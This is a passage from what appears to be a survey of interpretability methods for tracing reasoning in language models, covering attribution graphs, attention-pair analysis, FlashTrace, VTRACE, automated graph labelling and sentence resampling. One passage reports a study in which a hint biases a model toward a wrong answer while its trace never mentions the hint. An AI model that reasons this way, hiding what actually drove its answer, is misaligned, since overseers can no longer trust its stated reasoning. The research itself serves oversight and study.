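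Reasoning traces contain many steps where the model chooses between options it wrote earlier. Suppose a model computing 17 × 24 first writes 17 × 4 = 58 and gets 398, then checks its work and gets 408. Its last line has to repeat one of the two results. The graph for that line would have strong edges from the "408" earlier in the trace to the "408" in the answer. But the reason the model picked 408 over 398 may lie entirely in the attention pattern, which the graph doesn't explain.

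In a small experiment, Dai and colleagues found this kind of retrieval in a five-layer model trained to find the shortest path between two points in a network, where the network was given as a list of connections. The model solved 98% of the test problems. To choose each next point, it retrieved the relevant connection from the list. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports signs that, in larger models, the middle and later parts of a trace refer back to the question, though it calls these patterns only suggestive.

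### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Anthropic's team published a method for explaining attention in July 2025. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that a head computes before it settles on its attention weights. The score depends on two vectors: one at the query position, where the model is looking from, and one at the key position, which it might attend to. If we write each vector as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

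$$s_{qk} = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, \left(f_i^\top W_{QK}\, g_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $a_i$ and $f_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature at the query position, $b_j$ and $g_j$ are those of a feature at the key position, and $W_{QK}$ is the head's query-key matrix. For example, if a query feature for "a name comes next" has an activation of 2, a key feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" has an activation of 3, and the weight between them is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score.

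The method also records how much each head contributes to each edge of the attribution graph. Researchers can then pick an edge, see which heads carried it, and look up the feature pairs that led those heads to attend there.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads combined a search for any name with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from what 3% to 10% of the model's heads read at "Sally". The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to change this many heads, probably because other heads compensate. When they held the attention of the remaining heads fixed, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

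In the World War II example, the heads attended to "correct answer" features, more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Moving those features to another option changed the model's response. The researchers then tried to trace how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, but error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

Their results on checking statements bear more directly on reasoning traces. When they asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, some heads responded to the match between "banana" and "yellow", and others to the mismatch when the prompt had "red" instead. Swapping the colour features that these heads read flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. The model seemed to do this with a feature for numbers separated by 5, and they found no clear evidence that it worked out the sum and compared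 it with 23. If models check their own steps in this way, a line such as "Let me verify: 17 × 4 = 68" might not involve a new calculation, and we would have to explain attention to find out.

One drawback of the method is the number of routes through attention. If a model has 8 heads per layer and information can pass through one of them or skip the layer, there are 9 options per layer and about 3.5 billion routes across ten layers. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder for the residual stream at every layer and only draw edges between neighbouring layers. But they lose the exact linear edges through MLPs that transcoders provide, so the explanations may depend more on the particular prompt. They also tried two alternatives, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graph.

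The number of feature pairs is another problem, which Ameisen and colleagues anticipated as a "quadratic explosion in complexity". If a hundred features are active at each position, there are 10,000 feature pairs between any two positions for a single head. A query near the end of a 5,000-token trace can attend to about 5,000 positions, so fully explaining where one head attends from that query means covering about 50 million pairs. Researchers can limit the analysis to the positions and heads that carry important edges, but then they leave out the competition between positions.

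That competition matters more as the text gets longer. A head turns its scores into weights with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum over all positions. Suppose one position has a score of 3 and every other position has a score of 0. Among 20 positions, it gets about 51% of the attention:

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + 19} \approx 0.51$$

Among 5,000 positions, the same score gets 0.4% of the attention. To get half, the position would need a score of about 8.5, or the head would have to give the others strongly negative scores. An explanation of why a head attended to one early step therefore also has to cover why it gave so little attention to thousands of other positions. Kamath and colleagues can compute the negative contributions, but they still have to find the important ones by hand. They also do not address how a head takes word order into account. If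 a trace gives a variable one value and later corrects it, the model has to use the later value and may rely on word order to choose it.

Their case studies use prompts of a sentence or a few lines, so the method's performance on long traces is unknown. Later work on attention includes *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025), which looks for the low-dimensional signals in tokens that cause a head to attend to them, and *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which introduces an interactive tool for studying individual heads.

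### Chaining one graph to the next

The most direct way to trace past a token the model wrote is to build another graph for that token. Dai and colleagues do this in GraphGhost. They trace the final answer token, find the tokens that contributed to it, and run the tracer again on each one that the model wrote. They repeat this until all paths lead back to the question, then merge the graphs.

For 17 × 24, the graph for "408" would trace back to "340" and "68". The graph for "340" would trace back to "17" and "20", and the graph for "20" would trace back to the "24" in the question. The merged graph could show that the model got the 20 from the 24, which the graph for "408" alone might not show. In the real example with an answer of 14, the merged graph showed the model copying the numbers 30 and 28 from the question and counting up its step numbers.

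To test whether GraphGhost had found the right tokens, Dai and colleagues gave the model only those tokens and checked whether its answer stayed the same. GraphGhost did better than random selection and an attention-based method, especially on arithmetic problems. This supports the choice of tokens but doesn't test the connections between them. The researchers warn that noisy tracing can add false edges and miss real ones. Tracing takes between half an hour and three hours per problem on one H200 GPU, depending on the length of the reasoning.

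The merged graph for a single problem records that one token contributed to another but not how strongly, so a comma can look as important as "340". Adding weights would be hard to justify. Suppose "340" accounts for 0.4 of the influence on "408", and "17" accounts for 0.5 of the influence on "340". Multiplying them gives 0.2, which looks like the influence of "17" on "408" through "340". But the 0.4 comes from a graph in which "340" is fixed. If the model had written "350" instead, other features would have been active and attention might have moved, so the effect on the answer couldn't be calculated from the 0.4.

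### Following importance back to the question

Other methods trace importance between tokens instead of features. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) points out that earlier methods treated each generated token as if it depended only on the prompt. The paper's own method passes influence back through the intermediate text, but it works well only if all influence is positive and the shares for each token add up to one. It therefore can't show when one step has a negative influence on another.

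FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, does this for long traces. It saves time by explaining a whole span of tokens at once. In attention, the contribution of a source token $j$ to a target token $i$ is a vector $v_j$ multiplied by an attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$. The vector is the same for every target, so the method can add up the weights first:

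$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

If three tokens in the span attend to "340" with weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the method calculates the vector for "340" once and multiplies it by 0.6. For a span of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while the fastest existing method in the comparison took over 38 minutes. Pan and colleagues report a speed-up of over 130 times.

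FlashTrace traces the answer back to the question in hops. It first divides the importance for the answer among all earlier tokens. The shares that fall on reasoning tokens become the weights for another pass, which traces those tokens back. Suppose the first pass gives 15% to the question and 85% to the reasoning, and the next pass assigns 40% of the reasoning's share to the question. The question then has 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.40 = 49%, and the other 51% is still in the reasoning. Each hop measures what flowed into the activations at the reasoning tokens. It doesn't explain why the model gave those tokens a high probability, so the method still doesn't account for sampling.

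Pan and colleagues tested FlashTrace on RULER, a set of retrieval and tracking tasks, and on two reasoning datasets, MATH and MorehopQA. On the hardest RULER task that required following a chain of variables, FlashTrace ranked 51% of the relevant tokens in its top tenth, compared with 17% for the best alternative. When the model had to retrieve eight separate facts, that share was 7.5%, about the same as for the best alternative. The main RULER tests used texts of just 1,024 tokens.

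MATH and MorehopQA have no list of relevant tokens, so the researchers removed the highest-ranked parts of the question and measured how quickly the probability of the model's original output fell. FlashTrace scored 0.348 on MATH and 0.128 on MorehopQA, compared with 0.354 and 0.146 for the best alternatives (lower is better).

The extra hops barely affected these results. On MorehopQA, the score was 0.127 with no extra hop, 0.128 with one, 0.130 with two and 0.133 with three. A related measure improved only from 0.209 to 0.205 with one hop. Pan and colleagues describe the gain from one hop as significant, but these numbers don't support that. Both measures test how well the method identifies important tokens in the question, so they don't show whether it found the right path through the reasoning.

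Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, object to stopping after a limited number of hops. In the multiplication example, the first pass leads from "408" to "340", the second from "340" to "20", and the third from "20" to the "24" in the question. FlashTrace uses one extra hop in its experiments, so it would miss this path, though it could still find a direct link from "24". Evidence can also spread over many weak paths, and fifty paths with a strength of 0.01 together matter more than one path of 0.1.

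The VTRACE method puts the direct influence between each pair of tokens in a matrix, then sums influence over every path. This is the same sum that pruning uses for features, with an added factor that sets how much weight longer paths get. For 5,000 tokens, the matrix has 25 million entries, which is easy to handle.

VTRACE is for models that reason about images. In one example, the evidence for an answer was an officer's cap. The cap ranked 164th among the image's 176 patches by direct influence, 51st by the strongest path, and 2nd when all paths were added up. Across six benchmarks, Yuan and colleagues restored the highest-ranked parts of the input step by step and measured how quickly the model's original response became likely again. The score was 0.610 with all paths and 0.470 with direct influence only (higher is better).

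Indirect paths made a large difference for VTRACE but almost none for FlashTrace. The two studies used different tasks and measured direct influence differently, so they don't establish how many hops a text-only trace of several thousand tokens needs.

FlashTrace and VTRACE assign importance to tokens but don't recover features. For 17 × 24, they might show that "340" and "68" both mattered for "408". That would be true whether the model added the two numbers digit by digit or estimated the total and looked up the last digit. Both methods also take the model's attention weights as given. If the trace contained both "398" and "408", they could show that the last line drew on "408", but not why the model attended to it.

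## Can anyone read the graph that results?

Circuit tracing works for about a quarter of prompts. When it works, a trained researcher needs one to two hours to understand the graph for a single token of a short prompt. At that rate, nobody could read a graph for every token of a reasoning trace. Software has begun to do some of the reading, but so far only on short prompts.

### What pruning leaves out

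Ameisen and colleagues show what pruning costs for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", where the target token is "SG":

| Share of influence that pruning aims to keep | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the remaining nodes comes from other nodes that a reader can still see and interpret. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more. With $A_{ts}$ for input shares and $r_t$ for influence on the output, as before, it is

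$$C = \frac{\sum_t r_t \left(1 - \sum_{e \in E} A_{te}\right)}{\sum_t r_t}$$

where $E$ contains the error nodes and every node that pruning removed. Suppose a graph has two features with influences of 0.6 and 0.2, which get 10% and 50% of their input from nodes in $E$. The completeness is then (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.8.

For a graph of just six words of text, the default setting leaves out 30% of the weighted input to the 55 nodes. Pruning from 236 nodes to 137 lowers the score by only 0.04, but pruning from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node removed.

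Completeness is also the more lenient of the two scores Ameisen and colleagues use. The stricter one, the replacement score, is the share of influence a reader can trace from the output back to the input tokens without hitting an error node. If every feature on a path gets 80% of its input from visible nodes, completeness is 0.8, but after three steps only 0.8³, or 51%, of the influence still leads back to the input.

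Their figures fit this pattern. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the graph from a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was nearly the same at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37. On a different prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of the corresponding path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, which roughly match the replacement scores. The match is partly luck, since the path lengths come from another prompt, but it suggests that small losses at each step compound into large ones over a path.

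Published diagrams leave out still more. They often omit necessary but dull features, such as those that only indicate that the prompt is about maths. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't calculate scores for these diagrams.

The graphs also show only active features by default, but an output can depend on a feature being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features are on by default, and features for well-known people and things suppress them. To explain why the model made something up, a researcher must find out why the "can't answer" features were off. Researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Likewise, if a model writes 17 × 4 = 58 in a reasoning trace and carries on, we want to know why it didn't stop to check, but the features that would have triggered a check may be missing from the graph.

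### How long the reading takes

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimated how often the graphs are useful and how long they take to read in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a collection of case studies on Haiku. They got "satisfying insight" from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In those cases, a trained person could spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually had the overall picture within one to two hours, though testing it took longer. These are informal estimates by the people who built the tools, so a newcomer would probably be slower.

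At one hour per graph, reading a graph for every token in a 5,000-token trace would take 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work. At ten minutes per graph, it would take about 830 hours. If a quarter of the graphs were informative, the reader would have explanations for about 1,250 tokens, which might not include the ones that determined the answer.

This overstates the work in some ways. Many tokens in a trace, such as the second half of a word, are easy to predict and don't need a graph. Graphs for neighbouring tokens also share most of their nodes, so a reader can reuse labels. Lindsey and colleagues often found the same feature active on many nearby tokens, usually with similar connections, so a reader can often treat these copies as a single node.

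But the estimate of an hour or two comes from pruned graphs with hundreds of nodes at most. A graph built at the end of a 5,000-token trace could still have 50,000 nodes after pruning, and reading them at one minute each would take about 830 hours.

In practice, a researcher would choose perhaps ten tokens, prune their graphs much harder and spend a few days on them. Picking tokens that look interesting, such as every "Wait", favours decisions that are already visible in the text. If the model settled on an answer early and spent the rest of the trace justifying it, the decisive token might look ordinary. A researcher therefore needs a reason to pick a token that doesn't depend on how it looks, such as evidence that its sentence affects the final answer.

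### Why summaries get less reliable

Researchers group features by hand, and the right groups depend on the prompt. The three "digital" features from the "DAG" example might not belong together in a sentence about digital cameras. Ameisen and colleagues describe this grouping as labour-intensive and likely to lose information. They leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense, which is reasonable to ask for a diagram with ten groups but much harder to do for one with a thousand.

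The researchers need to group features partly because of feature splitting, where a transcoder learns many narrow features in place of one general feature. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature they found was active on only some. Features also seemed to become more specific as the transcoder got larger. A smaller transcoder might help, but it would capture less of the model's computation.

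Feature splitting would make a long trace hard to summarise. Suppose a model checks its arithmetic at tokens 800, 2,100 and 4,300. If a different set of features is active each time, a reader could easily mistake one repeated operation for three separate ones. A reader could also mistake different operations for the same one, since two features with the same label may do different things.

Labels can be wrong even in simple cases. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found that they had mislabelled several features when they relied on example texts alone. For instance, they had thought that one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Researchers have no such complete test for a feature that seems to mean "this approach isn't working".

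Error nodes leave a different kind of gap, which more careful reading can't fill. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled, mixed-case letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could see that features related to refusal were active but not what had activated them. They think the prompt was too unlike the transcoder's training data. Reasoning traces might cause a similar problem if they contain half-finished algebra or private shorthand that the transcoder rarely saw in training.

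Finally, the local replacement model may work differently from the original. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change to the activations of both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Both measures got worse over further layers, and the size of the effect became inaccurate much faster than its direction. The researchers suspect that the fixed normalisation causes the error in size.

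So a graph predicts the effects of a change fairly well a few layers later, but poorly many layers later. A model has the same number of layers however much it writes, so this problem isn't specific to long traces. It matters for them because explaining the whole argument means relying on many graphs at once.

Suppose that in each graph in the chain from "408" to "340" to "20", a reader can follow 61% of the influence back to the input tokens, as in the example with the examiner interviews. The reader could then follow 0.61³, or 23%, of the influence through three graphs, and 0.7% through ten.

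Nobody has measured losses along such a chain, and the real figure could be much better or worse. The calculation treats every loss as equally important, but some of the missing influence may be irrelevant to the argument. Each new graph starts from a token the model actually wrote, so an error in one graph doesn't distort the calculations in the next, though it can send the researcher to the wrong token.

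### Can software do the reading?

If the problem is a shortage of expert hours, language models could read the graphs instead. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that in future it may be enough for features to be interpretable to AI. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* feeds statistics such as node counts to a classifier, so neither a person nor a language model has to read the graphs.

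The most complete attempt at automated reading is ADAG, which Arora and colleagues published in April 2026. It uses the model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. For each neuron in the graph, it calculates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output token. It then groups neurons for which both sets of contributions are similar across related prompts.

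The similarity score is the harmonic mean of the two cosine similarities, with negative values set to zero:

$$S = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

Here $a$ compares the inputs of two neurons and $b$ compares their outputs. If two neurons respond to the same words ($a = 0.9$) but push the output in opposite directions ($b = 0$ after the cut-off), their similarity is 0, while an ordinary average would give 0.45. Scoring such pairs 0 keeps neurons that promote an answer apart from neurons that suppress it.

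One language model then writes labels for each group. A second model is given only a label and the text, and predicts which tokens matter to the group. The label's score is the correlation between the tokens' predicted and actual importance. Arora and colleagues compared these labels with an expert's on eight hand-made groups from Llama 3.1 8B's graph for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The average scores for inputs were 0.77 for the software and 0.78 for the expert, and for outputs they were 0.81 and 0.65. But the software's score for each label is the best of 20 attempts, and the judge was a language model, so the comparison may favor the software.

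ADAG also did the grouping itself on the capitals questions, and the researchers tested the groups by switching them off. The model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without the group labelled "Dallas Texas", this fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Without the group labelled "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas". Both results fit the labels. Switching off most of the other groups had little effect.

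A more practical test used a prompt of about 50 words from someone in a rush who has five pills left over and can't remember which to take. The model's responses sometimes recommend taking all five. The researchers traced about 150 variants of the prompt and used ADAG to sort the neurons into 20 groups. On the original prompt, 28% of responses gave harmful advice. Switching off the 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the harmful share to 88%, although incoherent responses also rose from 5% to 21%. Doubling the activations of a group that responds to the word "ridiculous" raised the harmful share to 90%.

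These results are good because the software found groups that change the model's behaviour in the expected direction. It is also fast enough to be useful. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 addition problems in about six hours on four GPUs, not counting the time for labelling. They also repeated the capitals analysis on Qwen3 32B, a larger model.

All of these tests used short prompts. Extending ADAG to a long reasoning trace would take more than computing power. A person still has to set the number of groups, which was 64 for the capitals and 20 for the pills. The method also relies on related prompts to show which neurons behave alike. Replacing Dallas with Oakland is an easy way to make a related prompt, but how to make one for token 3,000 of a failed proof is less obvious.

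*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) instead keeps transcoder features and tests them on specially written prompts. For the Dallas question, one prompt is "entity: A city in Texas, USA is Dallas". The software first selects the features that account for 95% of the influence, which typically reduces 600–5,000 features to 200–700. It then records where each feature is most active across the prompts, and groups and names the features by their behaviour.

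Early tests of probe prompting used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and five short factual prompts on subjects such as state capitals and basketball. Simplifying the graphs lowered average completeness from 0.90 to 0.83 and the replacement score from 0.70 to 0.54. These tests did not include a long trace either. A long trace would also need many more test prompts, because it keeps introducing new concepts.

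### Shorter is not the same as faithful

A summary can be easy to read and still be wrong about how the model works. The scores for probe prompting don't reveal such errors because they measure how much influence passes through the grouped features. Shuffling all the labels would leave the scores unchanged.

ADAG's label scores come closer, but a label can predict which tokens matter and still be wrong about what a group does. The software labelled one group in the pills experiment "urgent medication reminders". Switching the group off stopped the harmful advice completely, which seems to fit the label, but Arora and colleagues concluded that the group was probably responsible for following instructions in general.

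A better test of a summary is whether a reader can use it to predict what happens when someone interferes with the model. For example, "The model adds the two numbers" correctly predicts Haiku's answer of 95 to 36 + 59. But Ameisen and colleagues found one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, but the last digit became the one you get from adding 9 to itself. A reader couldn't have predicted this from the one-line summary.

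The longer account also makes a wrong prediction. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. If even the best-understood graphs lead to wrong predictions about a two-digit sum, a paragraph that summarizes 50,000 nodes deserves much less trust until someone has tested its predictions.

A shorter description can sometimes be more informative than a longer one. Der and colleagues compared their turn-averaged features with ordinary ones on the incorrect answer "The highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 is 95." One of the turn-averaged features was for incorrect answers to puzzles of this kind. The ordinary features, summed over the turn, were about digits and numerical reasoning, and none were about the mistake. The researchers chose this example because the contrast was clear, so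 it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

However, the turn-level features accurately reconstruct only the averaged activations. Their normalised reconstruction error was 0.097 on averaged activations and 1.799 on individual tokens, which is worse than the error of 1 from guessing zero everywhere. For a reasoning trace, features like these might show that a paragraph contains a mistake, but they couldn't show which digit went wrong or how.

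A short summary may not be faithful, which matters most when someone uses it to decide whether a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method is quite likely to miss the computation that matters for safety, and that finding nothing suspicious should reduce concern only slightly. They were writing about graphs that experts studied by hand, on prompts far shorter than a reasoning trace.

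## What can one sampled trace show, and what does resampling sentences add?

A reasoning trace is one of many that the model could have written for the same question. An attribution graph can estimate how much a step matters if the rest of the trace stays the same, but it can't show what the model would have written after a different step, and the final answer often depends on that. To find out, researchers have the model continue from a chosen point in the trace many times and count how often it reaches each answer.

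### From many traces to a distribution of answers

For a question $x$, the model gives every possible trace $y$ a probability $p(y \mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each trace ends in an answer $A(y)$. The probability of a particular answer $a$ is the total probability of all the traces that end in it:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{y:\,A(y)=a} p(y \mid x)$$

This sum has too many terms to calculate directly. If a trace had just 100 points with two plausible next tokens each, there would be about $10^{30}$ possible traces. But the sum is easy to estimate by sampling. If the model answers the question 100 times and 62 traces end in 408, the probability of 408 is about 0.62.

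A researcher can also sample from the middle of a trace by keeping the text up to some point, sampling a continuation to the final answer (a rollout), and repeating this 100 times to see which answers the model tends to reach from there. A single trace can't show this, because a trace that ends in 408 could come from a model that gets 408 in 99% of its attempts or in 5%.

### Two ways a sentence can matter

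Suppose we divide a trace into the text before a sentence ($c$), the sentence itself ($s$), and the text between the sentence and the final answer ($z$). The probability of answer $a$ after the sentence is then

$$P(a \mid c, s) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid c, s)\; p(a \mid c, s, z)$$

Replacing $s$ with another sentence $s'$ changes both factors. It changes which later texts are likely, and it changes how likely the answer is after each of them. The fixed-text effect keeps the one later text that the model actually wrote:

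$$F = p(a \mid c, s, z) - p(a \mid c, s', z)$$

The total effect lets the later text change as well:

$$T = P(a \mid c, s) - P(a \mid c, s')$$

A graph for the final answer takes every written token as given, so at best it estimates $F$.

One sampled trace can give a very different picture from resampling. Suppose a model working out 17 × 24 writes 17 × 4 = 58 and gets 398. Its next sentence is "Wait, let me check 17 × 4." It finds 68, writes "340 + 68 = 408" and answers 408. Resampling the "Wait" sentence might instead produce "That looks right."

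With the later text fixed, swapping these sentences might lower the probability of 408 only from 0.99 to 0.97, because the corrected sum still appears just before the answer. $F$ is then 0.02. But suppose that 90% of rollouts end in 408 after the model decides to check, and only 10% do after "That looks right." Then $T$ is 0.8. A graph for the final "408" might show almost no influence from the decision to check, even though the model would probably have given the wrong answer without it.

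A long calculation near the end of a trace can have the opposite pattern, with a large fixed-text effect and a small total effect. If a researcher replaces it with "Now I add these up" and keeps the later text, the model has to state the total without working it out and may get it wrong. In a rollout, the model would do the calculation in the next sentence.

### What a graph shows about other possible tokens

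An attribution graph covers the alternative tokens at the position it explains. If the model gives "That" a probability of 0.7 and "Wait" 0.3, a researcher can trace both and see what favoured each.

The graph doesn't show what comes after each choice. In the example, the probability of 408 just before the choice is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, and the choice of token moves it to 0.9 or 0.1. If both tokens had led to 408 in 90% of rollouts, the choice wouldn't have affected that probability. A researcher has to run the model past the choice to tell these cases apart.

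Always taking the likeliest token doesn't avoid the problem, because the single trace it produces for each question can end in an answer that the model usually doesn't give. Suppose "So" has a probability of 0.4 and leads to 398, while "Wait" and "Hmm" have 0.3 each and both lead to 408. Taking the likeliest token gives 398, although 60% of sampled traces would end in 408.

Always choosing the most likely token also doesn't make the two effects equal. If a researcher replaces a sentence and lets the model continue this way, the later text can still change completely. Because this process has no randomness, one rollout is enough to see the change, but the researcher still has to run it.

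### How often a single token changes the answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, tested how much a model's final answer depends on single tokens. They had GPT-3.5 write a response to each question. At every position in the response, they took up to ten tokens that the model gave a probability of at least 5%. They sampled 30 completions with each of these tokens in that position and used a second model to extract the final answers. They then weighted the answers by each token's probability to get a distribution of answers at every position.

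One question was about an American actress born on 19 June 1972. At the start of the response, the most likely answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. At token 34 the model named Mia Sara, who was born on that day in 1967, and the distribution of answers shifted almost entirely to "Mia Sara". Writing "Robin" at that point would have led to completely different answers. The model's confidence in its answer was about 40% at the first token and close to 100% at the last. The model chose the most likely token at every step of this response, and this led it away from the answer that was initially most likely.

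Some of the decisive tokens looked trivial. On one maths problem, an opening bracket after "weekly consumption" led mostly to $3,528, while the word "by" led mostly to $504. (The correct answer was 21, which had been the likeliest answer at the start.)

The study covered 30 questions from each of seven tasks:

| Task | Type of question | Responses with an abrupt change in the answer distribution | Mean survival |
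|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Simple symbolic reasoning, yes or no | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Joining the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Maths, multiple choice | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k | Maths, open answer | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Knowledge, multiple choice | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Combining several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Writing a short story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

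Survival is the chance of getting through the whole response without drawing a token that would greatly change the answer distribution. If $h_t$ is the total probability of such tokens at position $t$, the standard formula is

$$S = \prod_t (1 - h_t)$$

Small risks add up over a response, so a 1% chance of a great change at each of 150 tokens gives a survival of $0.99^{150}$, or about 0.22. The paper prints the formula as one minus the product of the $h_t$, which would increase over a response, but its curves fall, so this is probably a slip in the notation. A change counted as great only if it was larger than a shift from an even split between two answers to about 92% and 8%.

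CoinFlip shows why both columns are useful. The answers never changed abruptly along the responses GPT-3.5 wrote, but the model had on average only a 20% chance of avoiding every token that would have changed them.

The survival figures are rough, because each token had only 30 completions. Bigelow and colleagues also weighted each completion by its probability. Likely completions already come up more often, so this counts their probability twice, and one very likely completion can outweigh the other 29. GPT-3.5 also isn't a reasoning model, and a model that goes back and checks its work might recover from some of these wrong turns.

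### A bias that no single sentence contains

In one experiment in *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how a hint affects a reasoning model's trace. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". The model answered each question 100 times in each condition. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the model chose the hinted answer at least ten percentage points more often with the hint. For each question, they picked one trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

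They then moved the first sentence of each trace into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 rollouts. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. In most traces, the share of rollouts that gave the hinted answer rose gradually. If one faulty step had caused the wrong answer, the share would have jumped at that step. Across the whole set, the word "Wait" was 30% less common when the model had seen a hint.

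One of these traces might not contain a sentence where the reasoning went wrong, though a reader would probably look for one. The missing "Wait" is even harder to see, because we can only detect it by comparing many traces. The experiment covers only questions where the hint worked, so it doesn't measure how often hints have this effect.

### How Thought Anchors measures a sentence

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, introduced a way to score every sentence in a trace. A sentence often matches one step of an argument, while a token is usually too small and a paragraph may contain several steps.

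Scoring a sentence takes two sets of 100 rollouts. The first set starts just after the sentence, so every rollout contains it. The second starts just before it, so the model writes a new sentence in its place. If the new sentence says the same thing in other words, as it may, the rollout reveals little about what the original contributed. A separate language model therefore turns both sentences into vectors, and a rollout from the second set counts only if their cosine similarity is below 0.8, the median in the data.

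Finally, they compare the answers. With $P$ for the distribution of answers after the original sentence and $P'$ for the distribution after replacements with a different meaning, the counterfactual importance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$D_{KL}(P' \,\|\, P) = \sum_a P'(a)\, \ln \frac{P'(a)}{P(a)}$$

In the 17 × 24 example, the answer 408 has a probability of 0.9 after the decision to check and 0.1 after a replacement sentence. The remaining probability is on 398 in both cases. The importance of the decision is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.76. If the probability of 408 had only dropped from 0.55 to 0.50, the importance would be about 0.005. The score measures how much the answers change, but not whether they get better or worse.

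Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems from the MATH dataset and chose ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each chosen problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. They stopped the analysis once over 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.

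Sentences that set out a plan, express doubt, or backtrack had the highest counterfactual importance. Calculations and recalled facts scored lower, although together they make up more than half of all sentences. A smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed a similar pattern on the same problems.

An older method gives a different ranking, with calculations having the largest effect. It interrupts the model after each sentence, makes it answer immediately, and measures how the answers change from one sentence to the next. The model can't answer correctly until it has done the calculation, but its earlier choice of plan may have already made that calculation inevitable.

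One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first arrives at 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, the share of rollouts that reach 19 falls steadily. In sentence 13 the model starts converting the number to decimal, and the share rises sharply. Forcing an answer at sentence 13 doesn't reveal this rise, probably because the model hasn't finished the conversion.

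The same rollouts can show how one sentence affects another. Bogdan and colleagues count how often a sentence similar to a given later one appears anywhere in a rollout, with and without the earlier sentence. In one problem, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s there are in the page numbers of a 488-page book. After writing that the difference was 187 − 98 = 89, the model was 24 percentage points more likely to remark that this seemed large than when that sentence was replaced. An earlier sentence that added up the 4s made the model 22 points less likely to check the hundreds place later.

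These results come from ten problems, all chosen because the model sometimes fails them. That choice makes differences easier to find. On a problem that the model always solves, every sentence would have an importance close to zero, including those essential to the solution.

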